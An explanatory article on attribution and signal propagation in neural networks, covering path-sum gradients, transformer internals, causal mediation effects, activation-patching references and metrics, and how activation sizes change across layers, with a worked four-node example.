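# Signal propagation and attribution in neural network computational graphs

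## The network as a graph, and why a node's output contains its inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It consists of a very large number of small calculations, most of which use the results of earlier ones. Attribution is the attempt to measure how much each of these calculations contributed to a particular output. Signal propagation is the related study of how the numbers inside a network grow, shrink and combine between the input and the output.

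Engineers write a neural network's training procedure, but training determines which calculations the finished network performs, and nobody writes those down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what networks can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability aims to close that gap by studying a network's internal calculations. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would help explain known safety problems and anticipate new ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives more everyday reasons for its study, including predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs and finding and fixing its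 errors.

A model's reasoning also needs checking, because a model can reach a right answer through poor reasoning, and a test that looks only at answers will not reveal this. Barez and colleagues caution that an account of a model's internals may capture one mechanism and miss others that do the same job, and that locating a mechanism is not by itself enough to control the behaviour reliably.

### Nodes, edges and the forward pass

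A network is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. In the networks discussed here, the edges never form a loop. Each node is a unit of computation, each edge carries one node's output into another, and a path is a chain of edges. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) defines the graph at the finest grain, where each node applies a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers who want to understand a network usually choose larger nodes, such as a neuron or a whole block of neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, so many researchers now use learned features instead. A learned feature is a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to one concept. The same network therefore has many possible graphs, and a statement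 about what a node contributes depends on which graph the researcher chose.

A typical neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results, adds a bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. A node's value, called its activation, changes from input to input. Running the network, called the forward pass, means filling in the input values and then computing each node after all the nodes that feed it, ending with the output.

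A very small network will serve for trying out every method by hand:

- a = x
- b = max(0, a − 1)
- y = 3a − 4b

The network has four nodes (x, a, b and y) and four edges. The edge from a to b has weight 1, and b has a bias of −1, so b stays at 0 until a exceeds 1. The edges into y have weights 3 and −4. Two paths lead from input to output: x → a → y and x → a → b → y.

| x | a | b | 3a | −4b | y |
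|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

We explain the output at x = 2, which is 2. We measure each contribution as a change from the reference input x = 0, where every node is 0.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

The gradient of the output with respect to a node is the rate at which the output changes when that node's value changes by a tiny amount and everything after it responds. The chain rule builds this gradient from the local slope of each edge, which is the rate at which the node at the edge's end responds to the node at its start. The product of the slopes along a path is the effect that travels along that path. The University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives* states that when a calculation uses a quantity more than once, its effects through each use are added together.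 Du and colleagues credit the general form to Bauer, who showed in 1974 that the gradient equals the sum of the slope products for all paths from a node to the output.

In the four-node example at x = 2, the short path has slopes 1 and 3, whose product is 3. The long path has slopes 1, 1 and −4, whose product is −4. The gradient of y with respect to x is therefore 3 − 4 = −1, so a small increase in x from 2 lowers the output. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one input, so it can be negative at x = 2 even though the output there is higher than at x = 0. At x = 0, node b is off, so its slope is 0 and the gradient is 3.

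Listing every path is impractical in a large network because the number of paths usually grows exponentially with depth. Backpropagation avoids this by working backwards from the output, storing one running total per node and reusing it, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of edges. Du and colleagues point out that these totals don't record the separate paths. A gradient of −1 could come from two paths contributing 3 and −4, or from a single weak connection.

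### The parts of a transformer

Most work on attribution inside language models concerns the transformer, the architecture that nearly all of them use. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. At each token position, the network keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer contains an attention block and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each block takes the current stream as input and adds its output to the stream.

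Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this view of the residual stream as the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. For a transformer with two layers, writing h₀ for the embedding, A for an attention block's output and M for an MLP's, the final stream is:

h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

The sum h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ is exact, but each term after the first is a function of the terms to its left. The network computed M₁ from h₀ + A₁, A₂ from h₀ + A₁ + M₁ (at this position and earlier ones), and M₂ from everything before it. Much of the difficulty of attribution in transformers comes from this dependence.

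Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. An attention block runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs together. Each head uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. For a given position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position up to and including it. It divides these products by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies the softmax function to convert them into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are called the attention pattern. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the given position.

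An earlier node can thus influence a head through the head's values, queries or keys. The values determine what information the head moves, while the queries and keys determine where that information comes from. The value route is linear as long as the attention pattern stays fixed, but the other two routes change the pattern itself. In effect, the network recomputes the strength of the connection between two token positions for every input, unlike in the four-node example.

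The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each entry after the nonlinear function is one neuron. The block's output is a sum over these neurons, each adding its own fixed vector scaled by its activation (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many nodes have to share the stream.

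The network multiplies the final stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum of one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP.

Normalisation complicates this sum. A typical transformer rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding. The common version, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so a change in one component slightly alters the weight of all the others. Researchers usually handle this by fixing the divisor at its value for the given input and treating the rest as linear. Under this approximation,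 which Barez and colleagues adopt in their survey, the stream can still be treated as a sum of contributions from its components.

If attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, a transformer made only of attention layers can be written as a sum over paths. With two layers of one head each, a signal can go straight from embedding to unembedding, through the first head only, through the second only, or through both in turn, so the sum has four terms. In a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, the signal at each layer can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the twelve heads. This gives 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, not counting token positions or MLPs.

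### The indirect object identification task

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers of twelve heads each. Wang and colleagues used it to study a narrow behaviour they named indirect object identification, or IOI. In each sentence, the first clause introduces two people, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the model has to name the other. For example, the right next token after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

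Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49 percent, however, because many other words could also follow. The logit difference compares only the two names.

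The model is tiny and the task trivial by 2026 standards, but together they are still useful for testing attribution methods. The right answer follows from a simple rule (find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other), and the question of which heads carry out each step is well defined.

### Relayed signals and downstream effects

In the last few layers, Wang and colleagues found some heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the final position, directly raising that name's logit. These heads get most of the credit for "Mary" in a tally of direct terms, but they would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it. They attend to "Mary" because the output of earlier heads, which detect that "John" has occurred twice, changes their queries. Those earlier heads add little to the logits directly. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes the general case,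 in which a head that adds almost nothing to the output directly may still be indispensable because a later head's attention depends on it.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) estimates that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear transformation of the stream it received, the same whatever token the model is about to predict. The estimate comes from a single preprint and one model, trained for that study on the GPT-2 small design, and a linear transformation can still be useful. But if the figure is roughly right, the size of a late node's output is a poor measure of how much the node added beyond what it passed on from its input.

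One could instead score a node by changing it, recomputing everything after it, and recording how the output changes. This credits early nodes for their indirect effects, but it also credits them with what later nodes contribute. For example, changing the embedding of "Mary" changes the whole calculation that follows, so the embedding's score includes the contribution of every head that later handles the name. A late head's score counts part of that contribution again, so the scores overlap and need not add up to the output.

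Net scores can also hide activity completely. At x = 4 in the four-node example, the output is 0, the same as at the reference, because a contributes 12 directly and −12 through b, for a net effect of 0. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) built a slightly larger toy network in which an input's direct negative effect also cancels a positive effect through a middle node. They conclude that paths, not single units, are excitatory or inhibitory. Their examples from real networks include a car detector in an image model that responds positively to wheels in the lower part of its view and negatively to wheels in the upper part.

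*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes an attribution graph, which records how strongly one node influenced another, from the computational graph, which contains the function connecting them. For example, a score of −4 on the edge from b to y at x = 2 is accurate, but it doesn't show that b stays at 0 until a passes 1.

The output of 2 can be divided between a and b in more than one way. The formula for y suggests attributing 6 to a and −4 to b, which sum to 2. But b gets all its information from a, so if it only relays that information, all of the 2 should go to a and nothing to b. However, b also applies a threshold that a does not have, and without b the output at x = 2 would be 6.

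## Choosing which contribution to measure and against what reference

The figures 6, −4 and 2 measure different contributions in the same small network. Epidemiologists had to separate such contributions when they studied how treatments work. A contraceptive pill, for instance, might raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives definitions that separate such routes even in nonlinear systems. Researchers now apply these definitions to neural networks, often under the name causal mediation analysis.

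### Total, direct and indirect effects

Each effect compares a node X's actual value x with a reference value x*. Let Z be the nodes between X and the output, and let Z(x) be their values when X = x. Let Y(x, z) be the output when X = x and Z = z.

- Total effect: Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- Direct effect: Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- Indirect effect: Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

The direct effect is the change in the output when X changes but Z keeps its reference value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when X keeps its reference value but Z takes the value it would have had if X had changed. Pearl called these effects "natural" because Z always has a value that the system itself would produce. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted the direct effect from Robins and Greenland, who named it the pure direct effect in 1992. A researcher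 can also hold Z at any chosen value z, which gives the controlled direct effect, Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z). This effect has no indirect counterpart, because holding nodes constant cannot block the direct edge from X to the output.

In the four-node example, a changes from 0 to 2, and its total effect on y is 2. For the direct effect, b stays at 0, so y rises to 3 × 2 = 6. For the indirect effect, y still receives a = 0 but b takes the value 1, so y falls to −4. The two effects add up to the total, even with the threshold inside b, because y is the sum of a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b.

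The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect when the two routes interact. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) gives an example with M = X and Y = X × M. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. But the direct effect is 1 × 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 = 0, because raising one factor alone leaves the product at 0. When X goes from 1 to 0, the total, direct and indirect effects are all −1. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. This becomes an ordinary sum only when reversing the change flips the sign of the indirect effect, as in a linear system.

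Attention heads contain this kind of product because each head multiplies its attention weights by its value vectors. An earlier node that influences both the weights and the values can have a large total effect but small direct and indirect effects. To address this, Kawakami and Tian move X in tiny steps, split the effect of each step into a direct and an indirect part, and add up the parts. In their example, each route then gets ½. Some gradient methods for networks use the same idea.

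One difficulty Pearl identified with natural effects doesn't arise in a neural network. Measuring these effects requires observing the same patient both with and without the treatment, which a clinical trial normally can't do, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same input as often as needed.

Pearl also extended the definitions to any chosen set of paths. Each node receives values from the changed run along the chosen edges and values from the reference run along all other edges. The path x → a → y then has an effect of 6, and x → a → b → y has an effect of −4.

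### What a node adds to what it inherits

None of these effects separates what a node adds from what it passes on. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that does. In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which then delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution is the delay it adds beyond what it inherited from A.

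Their method gives every node a noise term, which stands for whatever its inputs do not determine. Suppose that each train passes on its whole delay:

- A = N₁
- B = A + N₂
- C = B + N₃

Substituting each equation into the next gives C = N₁ + N₂ + N₃, so C depends only on independent noise terms, one per train. A node's contribution is the drop in uncertainty about the output when its noise term becomes known:

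contribution of node j = U(output | T) − U(output | T and Nⱼ)

Here U is the remaining uncertainty, measured as variance or entropy, and T is the set of noise terms already known. If the three noise terms have variances of 9, 4 and 1, C has a variance of 14, of which B contributes 4. Forcing B to run on time would remove 13, because it would also cancel A's delay.

The two figures for B correspond to two kinds of intervention. An ordinary intervention cuts a node off from its inputs and sets it to a chosen value. Janzing and colleagues use a structure-preserving intervention, which keeps the node's equation and replaces only the noise. B becomes A + n, where n is a new draw from the usual distribution of N₂. B still inherits A's delay, and the overall pattern of delays does not change.

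When noise terms interact, a node's contribution depends on which terms are already known. Suppose one fair coin sets X and a second determines whether Y copies or reverses X. Learning the first coin alone gives no information about Y, but learning it after the second determines Y completely, which is 1 bit of information. Janzing and colleagues handle this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They average how much each noise term reduces the uncertainty over every order in which the terms could become known. Each coin gets (0 + 1)/2 = ½ bit, and the shares add up to the output's total uncertainty. But the number of orders grows very quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for ten nodes.

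A node that only copies its parent adds no noise, so its contribution is 0. This result depends on which nodes the graph includes. If a researcher leaves the parent out, the parent's noise becomes part of the copy's noise, and the copy gets the parent's share.

If the hidden nodes of a trained network are deterministic, the input fixes their activations, so they have no noise of their own. If x in the four-node example is 0 or 2 with equal probability, then y is also 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. All of this variance is attributed to x and none to a or b. By the same reasoning, every attention head in GPT-2 small would score 0 on the IOI task, and all the variance would be attributed to the words of the sentence. This correctly identifies where the information came from, but it doesn't help compare hidden nodes.

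### A node's function, weights and bias

Since a hidden node's "own contribution" can't mean new information, one option is to measure the effect of altering part of the node's calculation while keeping its input the same. The table below shows this for b. The last column is the original change in y, which is 2, minus the change in y in the altered network.

| Version of b | y at x = 0 | y at x = 2 | Change in y | Contribution of the altered part |
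|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, a − 1), the original | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| 0, no node | 0 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| max(0, a), no bias | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| a − 1, no ReLU | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| a, no bias and no ReLU | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The sign of b's "own contribution" depends on what b is compared with. Compared with having no node, b contributes −4. Setting b's incoming weight to 0 has the same result as removing the node. Compared with a node that only relays a, b contributes +4, because the relay would lower the output by 8 and b's threshold limits the reduction to 4.

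The bias and the ReLU score 4 each, but together they also score 4, because b has its threshold at 1 only when both are present. Shapley averaging can also divide this 4 between them. If we start from the plain relay, the first part we add changes nothing and the second adds 4, in either order, so each gets 2.

### What drives a node and what the node drives

Researchers often judge a node by the inputs that activate it, which do not always reveal its function. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to compute the curvature of a surface from its shading. Its units came to respond to images much like the neurons in the visual cortex that neuroscientists usually took for edge or bar detectors. Because the inputs that drive a unit, known as its receptive field, did not reveal what the unit was for, Lehky and Sejnowski argued that one must also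 examine its connections to later stages, which they called its projective field.

*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) defines a neuron's effective receptive field in an image network as the area of the original image that can influence it, and its projective field as the set of neurons that receive its output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms more broadly, for a unit's sensitivity to the input and its effect on the output, and defines the unit's contribution as the combination of the two. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. At x = 2, b has an activation of 1 and a gradient of −4, so its contribution is −4. At x = 1, the edge from b to y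 has the same weight, but b is inactive and contributes nothing.

An activation alone therefore can't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output. Melander and colleagues measured both activations and contributions in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) than activations were. They then looked for channels that tend to contribute together and removed those most associated with a given class. For the class "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely unaffected. When they chose channels by activation instead, they had to remove more of them to get a similar result.

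An active node with a small contribution may have weak onward connections, or strong ones whose effects cancel. Liu and colleagues found such cancellation in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One early neuron was active on images of a 3 but barely changed the score for 3. Large positive and negative contributions nearly balanced across its 16,384 paths to that score.

### The choice of reference

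Changing the reference can reorder the nodes or reverse the signs of their effects in the same network. The table gives the direct effects of a and b on the output at x = 2, measured against several references. "Mean" is the average activation over the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 4.

| Reference | Direct effect of a | Direct effect of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| x = 1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
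| x = 4 | −6 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean (a = 1.75, b = 1) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Node a has a larger effect than node b when the reference is x = 0, but a smaller one when it is x = 1. The output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 4, so the difference to explain is 2 for both references, but each node's contribution changes sign from one to the other. When the reference is the mean, b contributes nothing because its activation at x = 2 equals its mean.

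Setting an activation to zero is the simplest choice and needs no second input. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A node's activation may never be near zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can give later nodes values unlike any they received in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, suggests using zero when no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

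The dataset mean is usually a more typical value, and subtracting it removes the part of an activation that is the same for all inputs. The means of several nodes can still form an impossible combination. In the table, setting *a* to its mean of 1.75 would produce 0.75 for *b*, but *b*'s mean is 1.

Resampling, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines it, replaces a node's activation with its activation on a second, randomly drawn input. The replacement is a value the node really takes, which a mean may not be, and values copied together from one input are consistent with one another. Because a single draw is arbitrary, the researcher averages the results over many draws. In the four-node example, this gives the same result as using the mean because y is linear in a and b, but in a deeper network the two can differ. A random input also differs from the original in many ways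 at once, so the score combines the effects of all those differences.

A matched counterfactual changes only one thing. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, replace "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The comparison picks out nodes that distinguish the two people. It misses nodes that respond to political leaders in general, or that prepare the model to name a country, because they behave the same way in both sentences. On the IOI task, changing which name appears twice tests how the model finds the right name, while replacing all the names tests nearly everything involved in the task. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, treats the counterfactual as essentially defining the task. It uses one counterfactual that swaps the symbol of the right answer and another that swaps its content.

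In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared matched counterfactuals with an older method that adds random noise to the embeddings of key words. They tested GPT-2 XL on facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Scores peaked clearly at the MLPs around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak was no longer noticeable when they replaced the Eiffel Tower with another landmark. Across their settings, the highest scores with noise were two to five times those with replacement.

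On the IOI task, noise gave one early head of GPT-2 small a negative score, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. Noise largely removed the head's usual attention to the earlier copy of the name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms and recommend replacing words instead. They do not dismiss every result from noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise did.

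### The choice of output measure

The logit difference suits comparing two answers because it is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. If we set normalisation aside, it also splits into one term per component, as a single logit does. But it can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely, even if the right one has not improved. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

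Probability is easier to understand, but how much it changes depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probability also mixes how strongly the model favors one name over the other with how likely it is to output a name at all. Suppose a model gives "Mary" 49 percent and "John" 1.4 percent, close to GPT-2 small's averages on the IOI task. One head adds 2 to both names' logits, and another adds 1 to Mary's alone. The first would raise Mary's probability to about 86 percent and the second to about 72 percent. The first head therefore ranks higher by probability, but the second ranks higher by logit difference, with a score of 1 against 0.

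The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole original distribution over next tokens, P, with the changed distribution, Q. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This makes it useful when no particular pair of answers is of interest, or when some nodes work against the right answer and could offset others in a score. But it also reflects changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

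Zhang and Nanda found such a disagreement on real heads. GPT-2 small has two main heads that lower the correct name's logit. With the same words replaced, measuring probability identified only one of them, while measuring the logit difference or the KL divergence identified both. A probability already close to 0 cannot fall much further, so heads that lower it are easy to miss. Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference for most work on language models, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, who also recommend calculating several measures because this takes little extra work.

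### From question to quantity

The reference input should differ from the original only in the feature being studied, and the output measure should respond to that difference and little else. For example, to explain why a model predicted "Mary" rather than "John", one can use a reference sentence that repeats "Mary" instead of "John" and measure the difference between the two names' logits. Resampled inputs and the KL divergence are better suited to measuring how much an attention head matters across ordinary text.

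| Question | Quantity | In the four-node example, x = 2 against x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the output change if this node changes and everything after it responds? | Total effect | 2 for a |
| How much does the node send straight to the output? | Direct effect | 6 for a |
| How much of its influence passes through a certain later node? | Indirect or path-specific effect | −4 for a through b |
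| Where did the variation in the output originate? | Intrinsic causal contribution | All from x |
| What does the node's own calculation change? | Comparison with an altered node that has the same input | 4 for b, against a plain relay |
| What makes the node active? | Receptive field | b is active when x exceeds 1 |
| What happens to the output when the node is more active? | Projective field | y falls by 4 for each unit of b |

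## Tracking how large signals are as they pass through the layers

Signal propagation analysis records how large the activations are at each layer when a network runs on ordinary inputs. This shows where the signal fades, where it grows out of control and which layers change it most. Unlike measuring a total or direct effect, the analysis needs no reference input or output measure. It also takes little compute and requires no task, so it is a good way to start studying an unfamiliar network. If the weights are random, researchers can calculate the activation sizes without running the network.

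### Wide networks with random weights

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied plain networks with no residual stream. Each neuron adds up N inputs, with random weights of mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N and a random bias of variance σ_b². In a wide layer, each neuron's total is a sum of many independent terms, so the totals follow a bell curve centred on 0. A single number, the variance q, then describes the whole layer. If φ is the nonlinear function, z a standard normal random number and E the average over z, the variance at layer l is:

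q_l = σ_w² × E[φ(√q_{l−1} z)²] + σ_b²

A second number describes what happens to a small disturbance. If φ′ is the slope of φ, each layer multiplies the squared size of the disturbance by:

χ = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q z)²]

When χ is below 1, the network's representations of nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer, until they are almost indistinguishable; when χ is above 1, they move apart. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that χ also determines how the gradient grows or shrinks during backpropagation. If all layers have the same width, each one multiplies the gradient's variance by χ. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, which is an approximation.

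The ReLU sets the negative half of the totals to 0, so the average of φ² is q/2. Its slope is 0 for that half and 1 for the other, so the average of φ′² is ½. Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies the variances of both the signal and the gradient by σ_w²/2.

| σ_w² | Factor per layer | Variance after 50 layers, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 100 percent |
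| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 times |

Variance is a squared quantity, so at σ_w² = 1.8 a typical activation shrinks to about 7 percent of its original size.

Schoenholz and colleagues turned χ into a depth scale, −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9. They trained networks of many depths on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training worked only when the network was not much deeper than the predicted distance that information could travel. The theory therefore predicts well whether a design will train, but it can't be used to separate one node's contribution from another's because it treats all neurons in a layer as interchangeable.

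### Residual networks as collections of paths

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, as transformer blocks do with the residual stream. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the resulting formula in full. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, an input y₀ becomes:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

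A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. The main network that Veit and colleagues tested had 54 blocks, so it had about 18 quadrillion paths. More than 95 percent of these pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

Veit and colleagues deleted parts of trained image classifiers without retraining them. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a 54-block residual network, deleting one block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. The plain network has only one path from input to output, so deleting any layer breaks it, whereas deleting a residual block leaves half of the paths intact. Deleting 10 blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error rate was only around 20 percent.

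They also measured how much gradient reaches the input through paths of each length. To sample a path of length k, they chose k blocks at random and sent the gradient through those blocks, using the skip connections to bypass the others. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length. Nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 percent of all paths.

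That calculation adds up sizes, so it ignores cancellation, such as that between the slopes of 3 and −4 in the four-node example. Also, only the gradient splits exactly into 2ⁿ parts. The network's output doesn't, because the block f₂ receives y₀ + f₁(y₀) as one input, and a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into a part for each term.

A retraining experiment avoids both problems. Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that it learned mostly from short paths. Its error rate was 5.96 percent, against 6.10 percent for normal training. The difference was not statistically significant, so long paths were apparently unnecessary for training this classifier.

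### Attention without skip connections

Skip connections have another role in transformers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, considered a network of attention layers with no skip connections or MLPs. Its output is a sum over paths that each pass through one head per layer. The heads average vectors across positions, which tends to make the vectors more alike. Their attention weights then become more alike too, so the next layer averages the vectors even more evenly.

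Dong and colleagues proved that, for small enough weights, the differences between positions shrink at a cubic rate. If we set the constants in their bound to 1, a difference of 0.5 falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The matrix whose rows are the vectors for all positions approaches a rank-one matrix with identical rows, and the network can no longer distinguish one word of a sentence from another. The vectors may still have ordinary lengths, so a researcher who tracked only length would miss the collapse.

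With skip connections, some paths bypass most or all of the heads and keep the positions distinct. In a network with L layers of H heads each, the number of paths through exactly k heads is the number of ways to choose k layers out of L, times Hᵏ. Ignoring its MLPs, GPT-2 small has 144 paths through a single head and about 8.9 trillion through a head in every layer. Dong and colleagues argue that the network's output depends mainly on the short paths, because the long ones produce nearly the same output at every position.

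Dong and colleagues confirmed the collapse in three older language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, by removing the skip connections. According to their theory, MLPs should slow the collapse, but they hardly helped in this test. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because removing the skip connections gave the MLPs inputs unlike any from training. They also trained small attention networks on three toy tasks and computed predictions from paths of one length at a time. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing.

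### The size and direction of each layer's update

Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalises the input to each block but not the residual stream itself, so the stream tends to grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of this growth. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, and after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. After 64 layers its length is about 8, so another update of length 1 is only an eighth as long as the stream. Later layers could compensate by producing larger updates, but most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes the small influence of deep layers to the stream's growth.

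Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems and divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream entering that layer. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

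Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was near 0 in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative until about the middle layer, where it turned positive again. They interpret negative values as erasing existing information and positive values as strengthening it. But they caution that if a layer writes new information at a right angle to the stream while also erasing or strengthening something else, the measure doesn't detect the new information.

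In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually had little effect on the score. In BERT-Large, which unlike these models normalises after each addition, the later layers mattered more than the early ones. BERT differs from the other models in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation, and found the same contrast.

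They attribute this to Pre-LN, which divides a block's input by the stream's standard deviation. As the stream grows, the block's output responds less to a change in the stream, and the layer as a whole comes close to copying its input. The proof assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed. It shows only that the variance grows at a rate between linear and exponential in the number of layers.

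Sun and colleagues support this account by measuring the angle between the stream at different layers, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers were less than 0.2 from the layer before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because distances this small can occur even when no layer repeats another. If every update had the same length and was at a right angle to everything before it, the distance between the stream after two updates and after three would already be just under 0.2, and it would keep falling with depth.

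*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measures how many distinct states the stream passes through. The measure ranges from 1, when all layers' states are alike, to L, when they are all unrelated. For updates at right angles to one another, it equals 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Of the 16 language models tested, 15 scored 20 to 44 percent below this value, mainly because their updates were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding from such scores that a model wastes its depth.

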